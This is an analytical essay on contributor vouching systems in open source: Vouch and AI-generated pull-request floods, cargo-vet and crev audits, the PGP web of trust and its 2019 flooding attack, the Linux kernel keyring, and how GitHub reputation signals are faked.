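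A project can list the address of another organization's audit file instead of doing all this reading itself, and cargo-vet will download that file and count its audits alongside the project's own. A project that imports Google's audits doesn't also get the audits that Google imports from others, so its maintainers always know whose judgment they rely on. Organizations can also record that a version is bad. If that record conflicts with someone's approval, cargo-vet reports an error, and a person has to resolve the conflict.

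crev, which the programmer Dawid Ciężarkiewicz started in 2018, relies on individual reviewers. They sign their reviews with a personal cryptographic key and state how thoroughly they read the code and how well they understood it. They also record how much they trust other reviewers, and that trust passes along chains of people up to a limit. crev is therefore a web of trust too, but one made up of people whose reading others rely on.

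Neither tool removes the need to trust someone, since the quality of an audit depends on the reviewer. A hurried reader could have missed the xz backdoor, which its author had disguised as test data. When a project first installs cargo-vet, the tool exempts all existing dependencies, so nobody has to review them at that point. Projects can also accept every version that a named publisher releases during a certain period. This saves a lot of work, but a malicious release from a stolen account would then pass the check.

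Mozilla, Google and the Bytecode Alliance, a group that develops WebAssembly software, publish audits that others can import. But most Rust projects use neither tool, and a fairly small group of volunteers writes crev's reviews. npm, where the worms spread, has no widely used equivalent. Audits also take up the same limited reviewer time as pull requests, and many npm packages contain compressed code that is hard for a person to read.

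### The reply that vouching is meant for volume

Supporters of vouching can accept almost all of this, since Hashimoto built Vouch to deal with the volume of pull requests. A vouching list doesn't protect against a stolen npm token, but it is meant to help maintainers who have hundreds of unwanted pull requests to read, which a security key can't do. A project can use both, so it makes little sense to reject either one for not solving both problems.

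Vouching might make releases safer by saving maintainers time. Tarr and Collin both gave access to a stranger when they had too little time for their projects. Maintainers with more time may feel less pressure to hand over access to the first person who offers help. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Vouching becomes risky when it leads to more than pull requests. Zechner hoped to find future co-maintainers among Pi's contributors, and right9ctrl and Jia Tan both gained publishing rights on other projects after contributing useful changes. If maintainers treat a long list of vouches as a reason to grant write access, they base a much more dangerous decision on statements people made after a short introduction. A project can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve every release, however long the person making it has been a member.

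## How much work vouching saves and whom it keeps out

Supporters propose vouching to cut the number of pull requests that maintainers read, but someone has to read the introductions and decide whom to admit. Vouching saves work only if this takes less time than the reviews it prevents. It may also turn away people the maintainers would have wanted.

### An estimate in round numbers

Suppose N people without a vouch each want to send one change to a project. With no gate, maintainers spend r minutes reviewing each change, or N × r minutes altogether. With a gate, a share of these people, a, ask for a vouch, and the others give up. Maintainers spend v minutes on each request and admit a share, q, of those who ask. They then review only the changes from the people they admitted:

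time with a gate = N × a × (v + q × r)

The gate therefore saves time when a(v + qr) is less than r.

Suppose 100 people each want to submit one contribution, and maintainers need 30 minutes to review a contribution and 3 minutes to consider a request to be vouched for. If 40 people ask and maintainers admit 20 of them, the requests take 2 hours and the reviews take 10. The project spends 12 hours instead of the 50 it would take to review all 100 contributions.

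That saving depends on introductions taking some effort to write. If agents write them, everyone can ask to be vouched for, and if the introductions are convincing, maintainers may admit 90 of the 100. The requests then take 5 hours and the reviews take 45, so the gate saves no time.

The first estimate also overstates the time the gate saves because it assumes that maintainers would otherwise review every change in full. In practice they dismiss much of the slop at a glance. If they spend 2 minutes on each of the 60 worst changes and review the other 40 properly, they need 22 hours without a gate, so the gate saves 10 hours instead of 38. Maintainers who also look through the changes the gate closed, as Pi's do, save a little less.

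| Arrangement | Requests | Full reviews | Quick looks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, full review of every change | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| No gate, 60 changes dismissed at a glance | 0 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Gate, 40 people ask and 20 get in | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Same gate, plus a quick look at 60 closed changes | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Gate, agents write the introductions and 90 people get in | 5 | 45 | 0 | 50 |

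The total depends mostly on what share of people ask to get in and what share of those are admitted. Pi's published figures cover what its gate closed but include neither share.

### Vouches that cover many changes

The estimate so far assumes one change per person, but a vouch also covers later changes. If each of the 100 people wants to send five changes, review takes 250 hours without a gate and 52 with one. Even if agents write the introductions and 90 people get in, the gate now saves 20 of the 250 hours.

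However, one admitted person can send any number of changes. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, describes a contributor to OpenClaw, an open source AI assistant, who opened 106 pull requests in a day, with a median of three seconds between them. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 53 hours, more than reviewing the changes from all 100 people in the first example with no gate. A project that vouches for people therefore still needs a limit on open pull requests, such as GitHub's cap.

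Vouch also exempts maintainers, whose own agents can fill the queue. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the creator of Cobra, a widely used toolkit for command-line programs, describes setting the coding agent Jules to work on two smaller projects before going on a cruise. The agent opened more than 120 pull requests under the maintainer's name, but these repeated only about five different changes day after day. The maintainer had to confirm each one was a duplicate before closing it.

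In company projects, much of the growth in pull requests may come from staff. Afroz and colleagues report that Kibana, Elastic's data display tool, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Elastic's employees presumably have write access, so a vouching requirement for outsiders would not affect their pull requests.

### OpenClaw's queue

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 54,118 pull requests up to mid-July, 16,859 of them in March.

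Reviewing March's pull requests at 30 minutes each would have kept about 50 people busy full time. With the proportions from the first example, a gate would reduce that to about 12 people, two of whom would only read vouch requests. The actual number of vouch requests would be lower, since some people sent hundreds of pull requests and would have needed only one vouch.

Bathija, whose employer Greptile sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, expects projects to start judging contributors by reputation, as email services do with senders. OpenClaw's maintainers merged 8.2 percent of pull requests from first-time contributors, 10.3 percent from people who had sent two to five, and 18.6 percent from people who had sent more. If OpenClaw had admitted only this last group, reviewers would still have rejected about four in five of their changes. Some of the difference in merge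 rates may be because people whose first changes fail tend to stop sending them.

OpenClaw's maintainers have tried to stay open to newcomers. Vincent Koc, one of them, told GitHub that a good proportion of the merged first-time pull requests came from people who weren't developers but had a specific problem to solve. They used an agent to write the change, and maintainers helped finish it. Koc got Steinberger's attention through security work, and another maintainer, Val Alexander, began by answering questions in the project's voice chat. Requiring an introduction probably wouldn't have kept either of them out. It is harder to say how many of the non-developers would have bothered to ask for one.

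### Sharing out the vouching

As a project grows, introductions can increase faster than the number of maintainers. Vouch's managers file lets a project share the work of vouching with people who can't change the code.

More vouchers also give a spammer more people to try. Suppose a project has ten vouchers, and each would wrongly admit a given spammer 5 percent of the time. A spammer who asks all ten gets in with probability

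1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

If two of them have to agree, the probability is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 9 percent

In the first example, having a second person read each request would add 2 hours to the 12. The calculation assumes that vouchers make mistakes independently, but an introduction that fools one of them will often fool others, so the protection is smaller than calculated.

Other communities require more than one vouch. Hackage, the package registry for the programming language Haskell, lets a newcomer upload packages after two endorsements, and nobody can take an endorsement back, according to Hackage's *Endorse user*. One newcomer got both within 15 minutes in July 2025. That is a lot of trust to grant so quickly, because other people install what an uploader publishes.

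Blinkenshell, a small hosting community, tried requiring three vouches, found that this kept out too many people, and went back to two. Its organizers also stopped members from vouching through chat. Members now have to log in and write a short reason, so that they think about the person first.

Delegating vouching doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer introductions from strangers. Ghostty has subsystem maintainers, who run one part of the project and can merge changes to it, but Hashimoto writes that they have no obligation to review anything. Cobra's creator has found that when a project adds co-maintainers, everyone picks the work that matters to them and the rest goes undone. Maintainers can easily leave introductions for somebody else, so a project that delegates vouching probably also needs a rota.

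### Denouncing people who appear once

Denouncing someone blocks only what they send afterward, and most people who send slop don't come back. If the projects that Raskin and colleagues studied had each denounced every sender after the first flagged pull request, they could have blocked at most 579 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests. If they had also shared their denouncements instantly through a web of trust, they could have blocked at most 712, only 133 more, or about 7 percent of all those flagged.

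Each denouncement would have prevented less than half a pull request on average. If a maintainer can dismiss a slop pull request in two minutes, each denouncement saves about a minute, and writing one with a reason takes about as long. Denouncing is more useful against the few accounts that persist, like the one with 52 flagged pull requests, but even then it can come too late. At three seconds apart, OpenClaw's 106 pull requests would all have arrived in just over five minutes.

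Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a contributor whom denouncing would probably not have stopped. Someone with almost no activity on GitHub since late 2018 sent Neil's project three pull requests that fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the fixes, and they were correct. Neil concluded that the contributor wanted credit on a profile that employers might see, and closed all three without comment. By then, denouncing the contributor would have blocked nothing unless they returned.

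Neil concedes that closing the pull requests may have been unreasonable. The sender might have been a beginner who picked the easiest task available, and asking would have helped to find out. With an introduction, that question would have come up before anyone opened the pull requests.

### What a lost newcomer costs

A project that loses casual contributors loses little code, but it also loses the few who would have stayed, which is the greater loss. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues, who found that casual contributors made up 49 percent of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2 percent of the commits (recorded sets of changes).

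In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) explains why the Zig project helps newcomers even when its maintainers could write the change faster themselves. He compares a first pull request to a bet on the person who sent it, since most of a contributor's value comes later. One contributor made it possible for Zig programs to set their icon on Windows, and Cro calls another contributor's work on cryptography invaluable.

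Adding this bet to the estimate can reverse the result. Suppose two of the 100 people would have become regulars, each saving the maintainers 100 hours over several years. If the gate puts one of them off, the project loses 100 hours to save 38. But if maintainers spend some of the saved time helping the 20 people they admit, they may gain a regular they would otherwise have lost to slow reviews. Cro says good pull requests to Zig have gone unreviewed for long periods, and that this may have driven away valuable contributors.

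*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes projects where a small core writes the code, often with agents, while everyone else reports problems and discusses what the software should do. Such a core can maintain or even increase its output while only one or a few people understand the project, and the problem stays hidden until somebody leaves. Robles and German place Ghostty among these projects, although its restrictions on contributing are milder than most because vouched contributors can keep contributing and take on more responsibility.

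Their argument is theoretical, without measurements. They don't recommend reopening projects to everyone, since that would bring back the review work that led to the gates, but they want projects to plan for new maintainers. Some projects already reserve beginner tasks for newcomers, but Robles and German found only six that did so in their earlier study of 209 AI policies, including LLVM and Firefox. Without such a rule, people using agents can take these tasks first, as a mentor complained in an email that Afroz and colleagues read.

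Newcomers' merge rates were already falling in projects without a vouching gate. Besides the 18.18 percent fall in one-time contributors' merge rate, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 61.9 percent of newcomers' pull requests for beginner tasks in the second year it covers and 42.2 percent in the fourth. The size of the change, the number of files and the length of the description did not predict which pull requests they merged, so maintainers can't identify promising newcomers from these features alone.

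### People whom nobody knows

Robles and German also warn of homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. If insiders choose who may contribute, they may favor people from their own circles. Future maintainers come from among the contributors, so the core team could become less diverse too.

Where an introduction is enough, newcomers don't need a contact in the project. But an introduction may reveal more about a person than a patch does, such as how well they write English or where they work, and personal details like these can affect whether their work is accepted. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Terrell and colleagues in which acceptance of pull requests varied with the contributor's status and with whether their gender was identifiable.

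Introductions also give maintainers little of the evidence they value. Of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 82.4 percent said that a professional response to first feedback strongly influenced whether they found a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. The figure was 81.2 percent for evidence of testing, but only 21.3 percent for a stated intention to keep contributing. Farid's introduction would consist mostly of intentions, and he can't show how he responds to a review until someone lets him contribute.

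Hashimoto could fairly answer that an introduction only has to put off people who won't write one, not predict who will do good work. It can put them off as long as writing one takes some effort.

### A public record with no appeal

Anyone can read a public project's VOUCHED.td file, where a denounced person's username stays listed with any reason the maintainer gave. Vouch's README uses "Submitted AI slop" as its example of a reason. The README leaves the consequences to each project and describes no way to contest an entry, so anyone who thinks an entry is unfair has to persuade the same maintainers who denounced them. Even if the entry is deleted, the project's version history normally keeps every earlier copy of the file.

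Neil writes that recruiters often find and screen candidates through GitHub, which is why some people send slop. A student who sent one careless change could have a public record of it when applying for a first job.

Maintainers also make these decisions while tired and annoyed. Hashimoto told SpecStory about a contributor who left the community after harsh feedback on a poor pull request. He felt bad and said he would have been more patient ten years earlier, but bad contributions now come so often that he loses patience immediately.

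In a project that requires a vouch, a denouncement blocks almost nothing extra, because Vouch can also close pull requests from unknown people. Removing someone's vouch would stop their pull requests just as well. The denouncement mainly warns other members not to admit the person again, which a private note could also do, and warns any projects that read the list.

Projects that want public denouncements could make them less harsh by requiring a reason, having a second maintainer hear any objection, and deleting entries after a year. Blinkenshell's organizers reduced a negative vouch from two points to one after noticing how much it discouraged people.

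### Whether open projects serve newcomers better

Without a gate, newcomers may get no response. Cobra has 118 open pull requests, and its creator had not meaningfully reviewed one in months. Pull requests to some of the creator's projects have waited for years, including clean, tested work from people who took time to understand the code. Farid might prefer a prompt message telling him how to ask for a vouch.

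Lamb no longer puts newcomers first. He says that doing so hurt regular contributors and slowed larger improvements to DataFusion. He also thinks people now learn programming better from AI tools than from overworked maintainers, which weakens one reason for mentoring them. He admits that newcomers may need a track record to get attention and attention to build a track record, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way. Cro's argument is a reason to doubt this, since motivated people can also go to another project.

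AutoGPT's team said GitHub's cap had made reviewing bearable again, and Koc told GitHub that OpenClaw had been building its own bots to fight spam before the cap existed. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, reports that Django, a toolkit for building websites, automatically closes pull requests that break its guidelines and tells each sender what was wrong and how to fix it. Wiles, who sits on Django's steering council, says this is working surprisingly well. None of these measures is a vouching gate, and the maintainers give only impressions, without measurements. Wiles does recommend Vouch, but advises projects to ask very little of newcomers at first and adjust later.

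Rahman and colleagues suggest a standard of fairness that suits both Django's system and Vouch. They want access to be "recoverable", meaning that people who are turned away learn what is missing and how to get back in, but they don't think projects must treat everyone identically. A vouching gate meets this standard if its message explains how to ask and somebody answers. Newcomers whose requests go unanswered are no better off than the people still waiting at Cobra.

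### Measurements that would settle it

Researchers could measure the effect of vouching more easily than the effect of AI tools, because projects adopted Vouch at different times and many never did. They could compare projects that adopted it with similar ones that did not:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose review time rose from 50 to 60 hours a month at projects with a gate and from 50 to 90 hours at projects without one. The gate would have saved 30 hours a month, even though maintainers who used it were busier than before.

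The comparison projects must have had a similar surge in pull requests, because maintainers tend to install a gate when the load is heaviest. OpenClaw's monthly pull requests peaked in March, so a gate installed that month would have seemed to work even if it had no effect. Ghostty is the obvious project to study because it was the first adopter, but Hashimoto's plan to leave GitHub would make its figures hard to interpret.

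The merge rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread because it depends on whether researchers count the pull requests that the gate closes. The rate falls if they count them and will probably rise if they don't. Useful changes merged per hour of review would be a better measure. GitHub doesn't record review hours, so maintainers would have to log their time for a few weeks before and after adoption, including time spent on introductions.

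Researchers should count how many newcomers return with a second merged change within a year, and how many later receive write access. A percentage could mislead here too. If 10 of 100 newcomers used to return and now 6 of 20 do, the share has tripled, but the project has four fewer returning newcomers.

None of these figures would include good changes that the gate turned away. A project could estimate how many there were by reviewing a random tenth of the pull requests its gate closes, as if the senders had been vouched for. In the first example, if all 80 people who didn't get in had still sent their changes, this would add eight reviews, or four hours.

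## What the PGP web of trust shows about chains of vouches

Shared lists would spare Farid a new introduction at every project, but only if a vouch means something to maintainers who have never met him and may not know the person who vouched for him. Users of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing messages, have relied on chains of vouches since the 1990s, and the phrase "web of trust" comes from them.

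### Genuine keys and careful owners

A PGP user has a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The user keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The user can also sign a file with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key made the signature and that the file hasn't changed since.

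Anyone can create a public key and put Olga's name on it, so Karin should check that a key is Olga's before relying on it. She can meet Olga, look at her passport and compare fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the key. If everything matches, Karin can sign Olga's public key with her own private key. People who know Karin can then use her signature as evidence that the key is genuine. The Linux Foundation tutorial *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* describes this as vouching for someone's identity, while Hashimoto uses the same word for a different claim.

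PGP software separates the validity of a key from trust in its owner. A key is valid if the user has good reason to think it is genuine. Its owner is trusted if the user relies on that person to check other people's keys. For example, Karin may be certain that a key belongs to her cousin but also know that her cousin would sign anything. GnuPG, a free program that does the same job as PGP, asks users "how far you trust this user to correctly verify other users' keys". The main answers are "I don't know", "I do not trust", "marginally" and "fully". Karin's answers stay on her own computer, so other people can see whose keys she has signed but not whose judgment she relies on.

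### The rule on a graph of six people

By default, GnuPG accepts a key as valid if the user has signed it, if one person the user trusts fully has signed it, or if three people the user trusts marginally have signed it. The signers' own keys must be valid too, and the chain back to the user can have at most five steps.

Suppose these six people have signed each other's keys as follows:

```
Karin signed the keys of Liam, Marta and Nils
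Liam, Marta and Nils each signed Olga's key
Olga signed Pavel's key
```

Karin trusts Liam, Marta and Nils marginally, and their keys are valid because she signed them. Olga's key is valid because all three have signed it. Pavel's key has only Olga's signature, and Karin has not yet decided whether Olga is careful, so GnuPG gives that signature no weight. GnuPG therefore doesn't accept Pavel's key, even though a chain of three signatures leads from Karin to him.

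If Karin decides to trust Olga fully, Pavel's key becomes valid. If a thief then copies Nils's private key, Nils can revoke it by publishing a notice that nobody should use it. Once Karin's computer has the notice, Olga's key is one signature short and stops being valid. Her signature on Pavel's key then stops counting, so his key becomes invalid too, although neither of them has done anything wrong.

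| Karin's situation | Is Olga's key valid? | Is Pavel's key valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts Liam, Marta and Nils marginally | yes | no |
| Also trusts Olga fully | yes | yes |
| The same, after Nils revokes his key | no | no |
| The same, but now trusts Liam fully | yes | yes |

Requiring three signers protects Karin from one careless friend. If each signer had an independent 10 percent chance of signing a fake key in Olga's name, all three would sign it only once in a thousand cases. The protection disappears if one person holds all three keys. Gillmor (2013) warned a GnuPG user about this in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, because nothing stops one person from holding many keys.

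A chain of vouches becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of five signers independently has a 90 percent chance of having checked properly, the chance that all five did is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The person relying on the chain also has no way to find out the real percentages. In *kernel.org status* (2011), a discussion among Linux developers, Frank Eigler wrote that a stranger's signature on a key doesn't prove how rigorously the signer investigated. He concluded that the reliable part of the web of trust is "only one hop deep".

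### How far the chains reached

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) measured the whole public network in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*. OpenPGP is the standard that PGP and GnuPG share. The researchers downloaded everything on the keyservers, the public directories where users published their keys, as of December 2009.

The study found 2.7 million keys. Only 325,410 valid keys, or 12 percent, had signed another key or been signed by one. Within that group, 44,952 keys formed a single large set in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. These made up 14 percent of the group and under 2 percent of all keys. The rest of the network was split into about 240,000 fragments, more than 100,000 of them single keys. Members of the large set could verify about 92,000 keys outside it, but the owners of those keys could not verify the members in return.

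Even inside the set, the average distance between two keys was about six steps, one more than GnuPG allows. Three quarters of the members could reach at most 3,300 keys in three steps and at most 30,500 in five. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that about 40,000 of the 45,000 keys are reachable within GnuPG's limit, but by their own figures this holds only for the best-placed members. These counts are also upper limits, because they could not see users' private trust settings and had to treat every signature as usable. Many keys had only one or two signatures, so they could not be accepted through three marginal signers.

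The network did not depend on a few central people. After the researchers removed the 240 best-connected keys, a set of 40,000 keys remained. In about 40 percent of the communities found by one of their methods, the signatures dated from within a month of each other, which fits with key-signing parties, where people meet to check each other's documents and fingerprints. The researchers judged that the web probably worked well in small neighborhoods and for people who signed keys often.

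Many users never got that far. GnuPG's handbook, in *Building your web of trust*, calls the shortage of signatures a social problem and advises beginners to start with one or two friends. The *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, written for people who maintain parts of Linux, says very few people understand how the web works. It recommends combining the web with a simpler method, in which GnuPG accepts the first key it sees under a name and warns if a different one appears later. This is the opinion of experienced administrators and does not show how often ordinary users made mistakes.

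PyPI, the registry for Python packages, provides some firmer evidence. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that uploaders had added about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys. About 30 percent of the keys were not on the major keyservers, and nearly half of those that were had expired or lacked a valid link to a name. That left 36 percent usable for a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3 percent of the files. According to *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion of the decision, 4 percent of uploads had signatures in 2016.

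The audit tested only whether someone could find a key and connect it to a name. A user relying on the web of trust would also have needed a chain of signatures to that key, so even fewer keys would probably have passed. Barker (2023) agreed that PyPI's old PGP support had major problems but objected that PyPI dropped it before a replacement was ready. PyPI has since adopted sigstore, which relies on central authorities to verify who signed a file, according to the Linux news site LWN.

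### The flood of 2019

The keyservers copied all their data to each other. Anyone could upload a signature on anyone else's key, and the servers attached it without asking the owner. They also never deleted anything. PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust* explains that the designers chose this because they feared that governments might force operators to replace one person's key with another.

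In the last week of June 2019, someone used both features to attack two well-known members of the PGP community, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor (dkg). Gillmor reported in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that his key had acquired about 55,000 bogus signatures, 17 megabytes in all, and that Hansen's had more than twice as much. GnuPG could usually no longer import Gillmor's key from the keyservers. On a machine that already had the key, checking one signed version of a program took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. People who could not import the key also risked missing a notice that its owner had revoked it.

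In 2011, Ulrich and colleagues thought an attack using fake signatures was unlikely, because GnuPG ignores signers whom the user hasn't chosen to trust. They were right that such signatures would not persuade anyone to accept a false key, but the 2019 attacker aimed instead to make a genuine key too big to use.

PGP's developers had known about this weakness for years. Gillmor had drafted a proposal for sturdier keyservers months before the attack, but the network's operators had not found a way to fix the problem. Neal (2019), a developer of the PGP program Sequoia, wrote that preventing such floods would require redesigning the keyserver software. Refusing bad uploads would not have been enough, because the servers copied from each other and a single permissive server could let bad data into the whole network (Gallagher, 2019, *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*).

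Hansen published a warning about the attack and advised people to stop fetching data from the network. On July 9, Koch announced a version of GnuPG that by default ignores every signature from a keyserver except those that owners put on their own keys (*GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, 2019). Koch acknowledged in a note on the change that people could no longer use keyservers to get keys for the web of trust (reproduced in Arch Linux, *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, 2019). Gillmor pointed his readers to a new keyserver that distributes updates and revocations but not other people's signatures.

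These changes protected users from the flood by discarding the data that made up the web. People could still give each other signed keys, but the public directory was no longer useful for connecting strangers.

### Debian and the Linux kernel

In December 2025 Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything uses the "cobweb of trust". Someone suggested Debian, a Linux distribution built by volunteers around the world. Its developers still hold key-signing parties, which many cryptographers apparently regard as play-acting. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, named the Linux kernel as another example.

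Both groups limit their web to people who work on the same thing, and each keeps a central keyring, or collection of members' keys. Debian's developers have long wanted everyone's key to be reachable from everyone else's. *Are you strongly connected?* (2003) reports one developer's measurement of how close they were to this goal shortly before a large key-signing at their annual conference.

The kernel's network began in 2011, after attackers broke into kernel.org, the site that hosts its code. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, asked developers who needed their access back to check that their machines were clean and to get other developers to sign their keys. Some of them doubted that key-signing parties were the way to do this. Jon Masters, quoted in another message in *kernel.org status*, had stopped going because he thought they were "mostly a show".

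The flood of 2019 did little to this group. In the discussion Gallagher took part in, Hansen (2019) wrote that he wasn't worried about kernel developers, whom he called close-knit and largely self-sufficient. He was much more worried about people with less technical knowledge. Two months later, in *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git*, Ryabitsev (2019) told developers that the keyservers had become unreliable. Many operators had shut down because a directory that never deletes anything cannot comply with European privacy law. The data on other servers was going stale because people had stopped submitting updates. Kernel developers now keep their keys in their own repository.

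According to the *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, the repository's instructions, a new key must be signed by at least one person whose key is already there. Administrators can therefore trace every key back to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still heads the project. Developers set their own copy of GnuPG to trust Torvalds fully. A script can fetch updates every night, but it accepts them only if the latest change is signed with a key that Torvalds or the user has signed directly. This rule is much stricter than the five steps GnuPG allows.

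Keys in the repository usually have an expiry date, and developers with kernel.org accounts get reminders 30, 10 and 3 days beforehand. If they let a key expire, they also lose access to the server. A forgotten key therefore stops working without anyone having to notice it.

The keyring is still in use. The change log in *Kernel developers PGP keys* shows seven new developers joining in about two weeks of 2026. During the same period, administrators were removing signatures that relied on the outdated SHA-1 hash function, which was impossible on the old keyservers.

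Kernel developers use these keys to confirm who sent something. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown describes how Torvalds turned down security patches from Kees Cook, a regular contributor, because Cook had signed them with an unfamiliar key. "The patches look fine, but no," Torvalds wrote. He wanted to know that Cook had really sent them. A correct signature would have confirmed that, but it would not have shown whether the patches were any good.

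### Plans to replace the kernel's web

The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel and hundreds of other projects, has been looking for a successor to the PGP web of trust since the xz attack. LF Decentralized Trust's 2026 progress report, *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, describes two problems with the web. It works only if the signatures are public, which reveals who has met whom. Ryabitsev also manages all the kernel's keys himself, manual work that few other projects could justify. According to the report, the kernel requires two signatures for entry, while the keyring's own instructions require one.

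Under the plan, two developers who know each other would exchange signed digital credentials through their own software. A project could then issue a membership credential that a developer could use to prove to a different project that they belong to the first. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else, would let developers show that they are real people without disclosing who they are. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the abstract of a conference talk for October 7, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) describe the system as ready for the kernel to adopt. Gore runs Affinidi, a company that helped build it, so his confidence deserves some caution. The kernel's instructions for newcomers still call for a PGP signature.

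Such credentials might have helped Lasse Collin question the accounts that pressed him to accept help with xz. They would have been less useful against Jia Tan, since a real person can also be an attacker.

### Whether a vouch can travel

In September 2025, before Vouch existed, johnfrombluff (2025) suggested in *Six degrees of separation* that maintainers might soon be unable to recognize AI-written code and could accept changes only from people in a PGP-style web. Another reader, neilbrown, answered that trust is not transitive. He trusts different people on food, music and judging character, and thought trust could pass from person to person in at most one of these cases, and then only a little. He added that code needs to be analyzed and tested on the assumption that it is buggy, whoever wrote it.

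PGP users vouch that a key belongs to a particular person. The correct answer is the same for everybody, and a passport check usually settles it. Vouching for a contributor is harder because whether someone should be allowed to contribute depends on each project's rules, for example on AI-written code. Even a careful maintainer's vouch can therefore mislead the next project. If neighboring projects agree about 80 percent of the people they vouch for, and disagreements are independent, 64 percent of vouches would still hold after two steps and 33 percent after five.

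A mistaken vouch does less harm, though, than accepting a false PGP key, which can mean installing an impostor's software. A project could therefore reasonably rely on a friendly project's vouches for pull requests, but not for write access.

It could also borrow GnuPG's distinction between valid keys and trusted owners. A project that accepts every name on another project's list treats that project as a fully trusted signer. A more cautious project could treat each list as marginally trusted and admit only people who appear on three of them, which would limit the harm one lenient project could do. But many PGP keys had fewer than three signatures, and newcomers would likewise appear on too few lists. Farid would have to introduce himself at three projects before a fourth would admit him without an introduction.

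It is simpler for a project to read other projects' lists directly and ignore any lists those projects import. cargo-vet already handles code audits this way, and the approach fits Eigler's view that only the first step in a chain is reliable. Farid would benefit less, because his vouch would count only at projects that read the list containing it.

Withdrawing trust is harder to pass on. Nils's revocation did nothing for Karin until her computer received it, and a project that reads another's list likewise keeps accepting a removed person until it gets the update. If every project updates once a day, a removed vouch can take up to five days to disappear from the end of a five-step chain. If a maintainer has copied the name into the project's own file, it stays there until somebody deletes it. A slow update does little harm if the person was only sending slop, but it matters if someone stole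 their account. The kernel's expiry dates limit how long a forgotten key can do damage. Entries in VOUCHED.td have no expiry date, so a project that wants old names to expire has to remove them itself.

The comparison with PGP doesn't hold for flooding. A stranger can't attach 55,000 vouches to Farid's name in a project's VOUCHED.td file, because nobody outside the project can write to it. The maintainers can also delete any line they regret. In this respect the file is much more like the kernel's keyring, which a few people maintain for one community, than like the keyservers.

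The old weakness can return if someone collects lists without choosing among them, as rosslazer's index does. Anyone can create a repository with a VOUCHED.td file and put any names in it. The index weights projects by their stars, so a list in an unknown repository counts for very little, but this protection depends on stars being hard to fake.

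## How vouches and reputation scores are gamed

Stars are fairly easy to fake. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) describes people who buy them or trade them with one another to make a project look popular. Anyone willing to do the same can therefore inflate a score that relies on stars.

People make themselves look more trustworthy than they are in six main ways. They can create many false identities, farm a long history of trivial activity, claim credit for work with well-known developers, buy or steal an established account, trade vouches with other members, or behave well until they have the access they want. False identities, farmed histories and borrowed credit take little time or money. Trading vouches and behaving well are harder to automate because they depend on relationships with real people.

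### Faked signals on GitHub

Cheng and colleagues collected cases of abuse on GitHub since 2020 from research papers, security reports and other sources, and sorted them into eight types. Four make a project easier to find: fake stars, trivial automatic updates that make it look active, popular but irrelevant keywords, and a name almost identical to a famous project's. A fifth is spam posted as issues, and the other three fake a person's standing.

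One way to game a reputation score is to add a false co-author. GitHub lets people credit a co-author by putting an email address in a commit message, and it doesn't notify the person they name. A project's owner can use this to make it look as if a well-known developer worked on the project. Cheng and colleagues describe cases where this makes a project look trustworthy, but a newcomer could gain reputation in the same way if a score treated co-authors as people who trust each other.

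Reputation farmers comment on or approve pull requests and issues that are already closed. This helps nobody, but it appears in their public activity. Others fake the profile page itself, for example by claiming to belong to a famous organization or by displaying a statistics panel with numbers from somebody else's account.

Late comments and false panels don't affect a merge rate, but trivial changes can raise it. Suppose an account has 2 merged pull requests and 8 rejected ones. Its merge rate is 0.2, which is below Good Egg's threshold for medium trust. If maintainers then rightly merge 17 correct spelling fixes from the account, the rate rises to 19/27, or 0.70, enough for high trust.

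Cheng and colleagues also built a detector for all eight types and tested it on 392 labeled cases (310 projects and 82 accounts). Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of abuse cases it catches, was above 89 percent for every type. It would do worse on GitHub as a whole, where abuse is rarer than in the test set, which had about as many honest cases as abusive ones. If 100 of 10,000 accounts were farmers, a detector that caught 90 percent of farmers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest accounts would flag 90 farmers and 990 honest people. A project that blocked every flagged account would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Cheng and colleagues don't estimate how common each kind of abuse is.

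### Why adding up vouches fails

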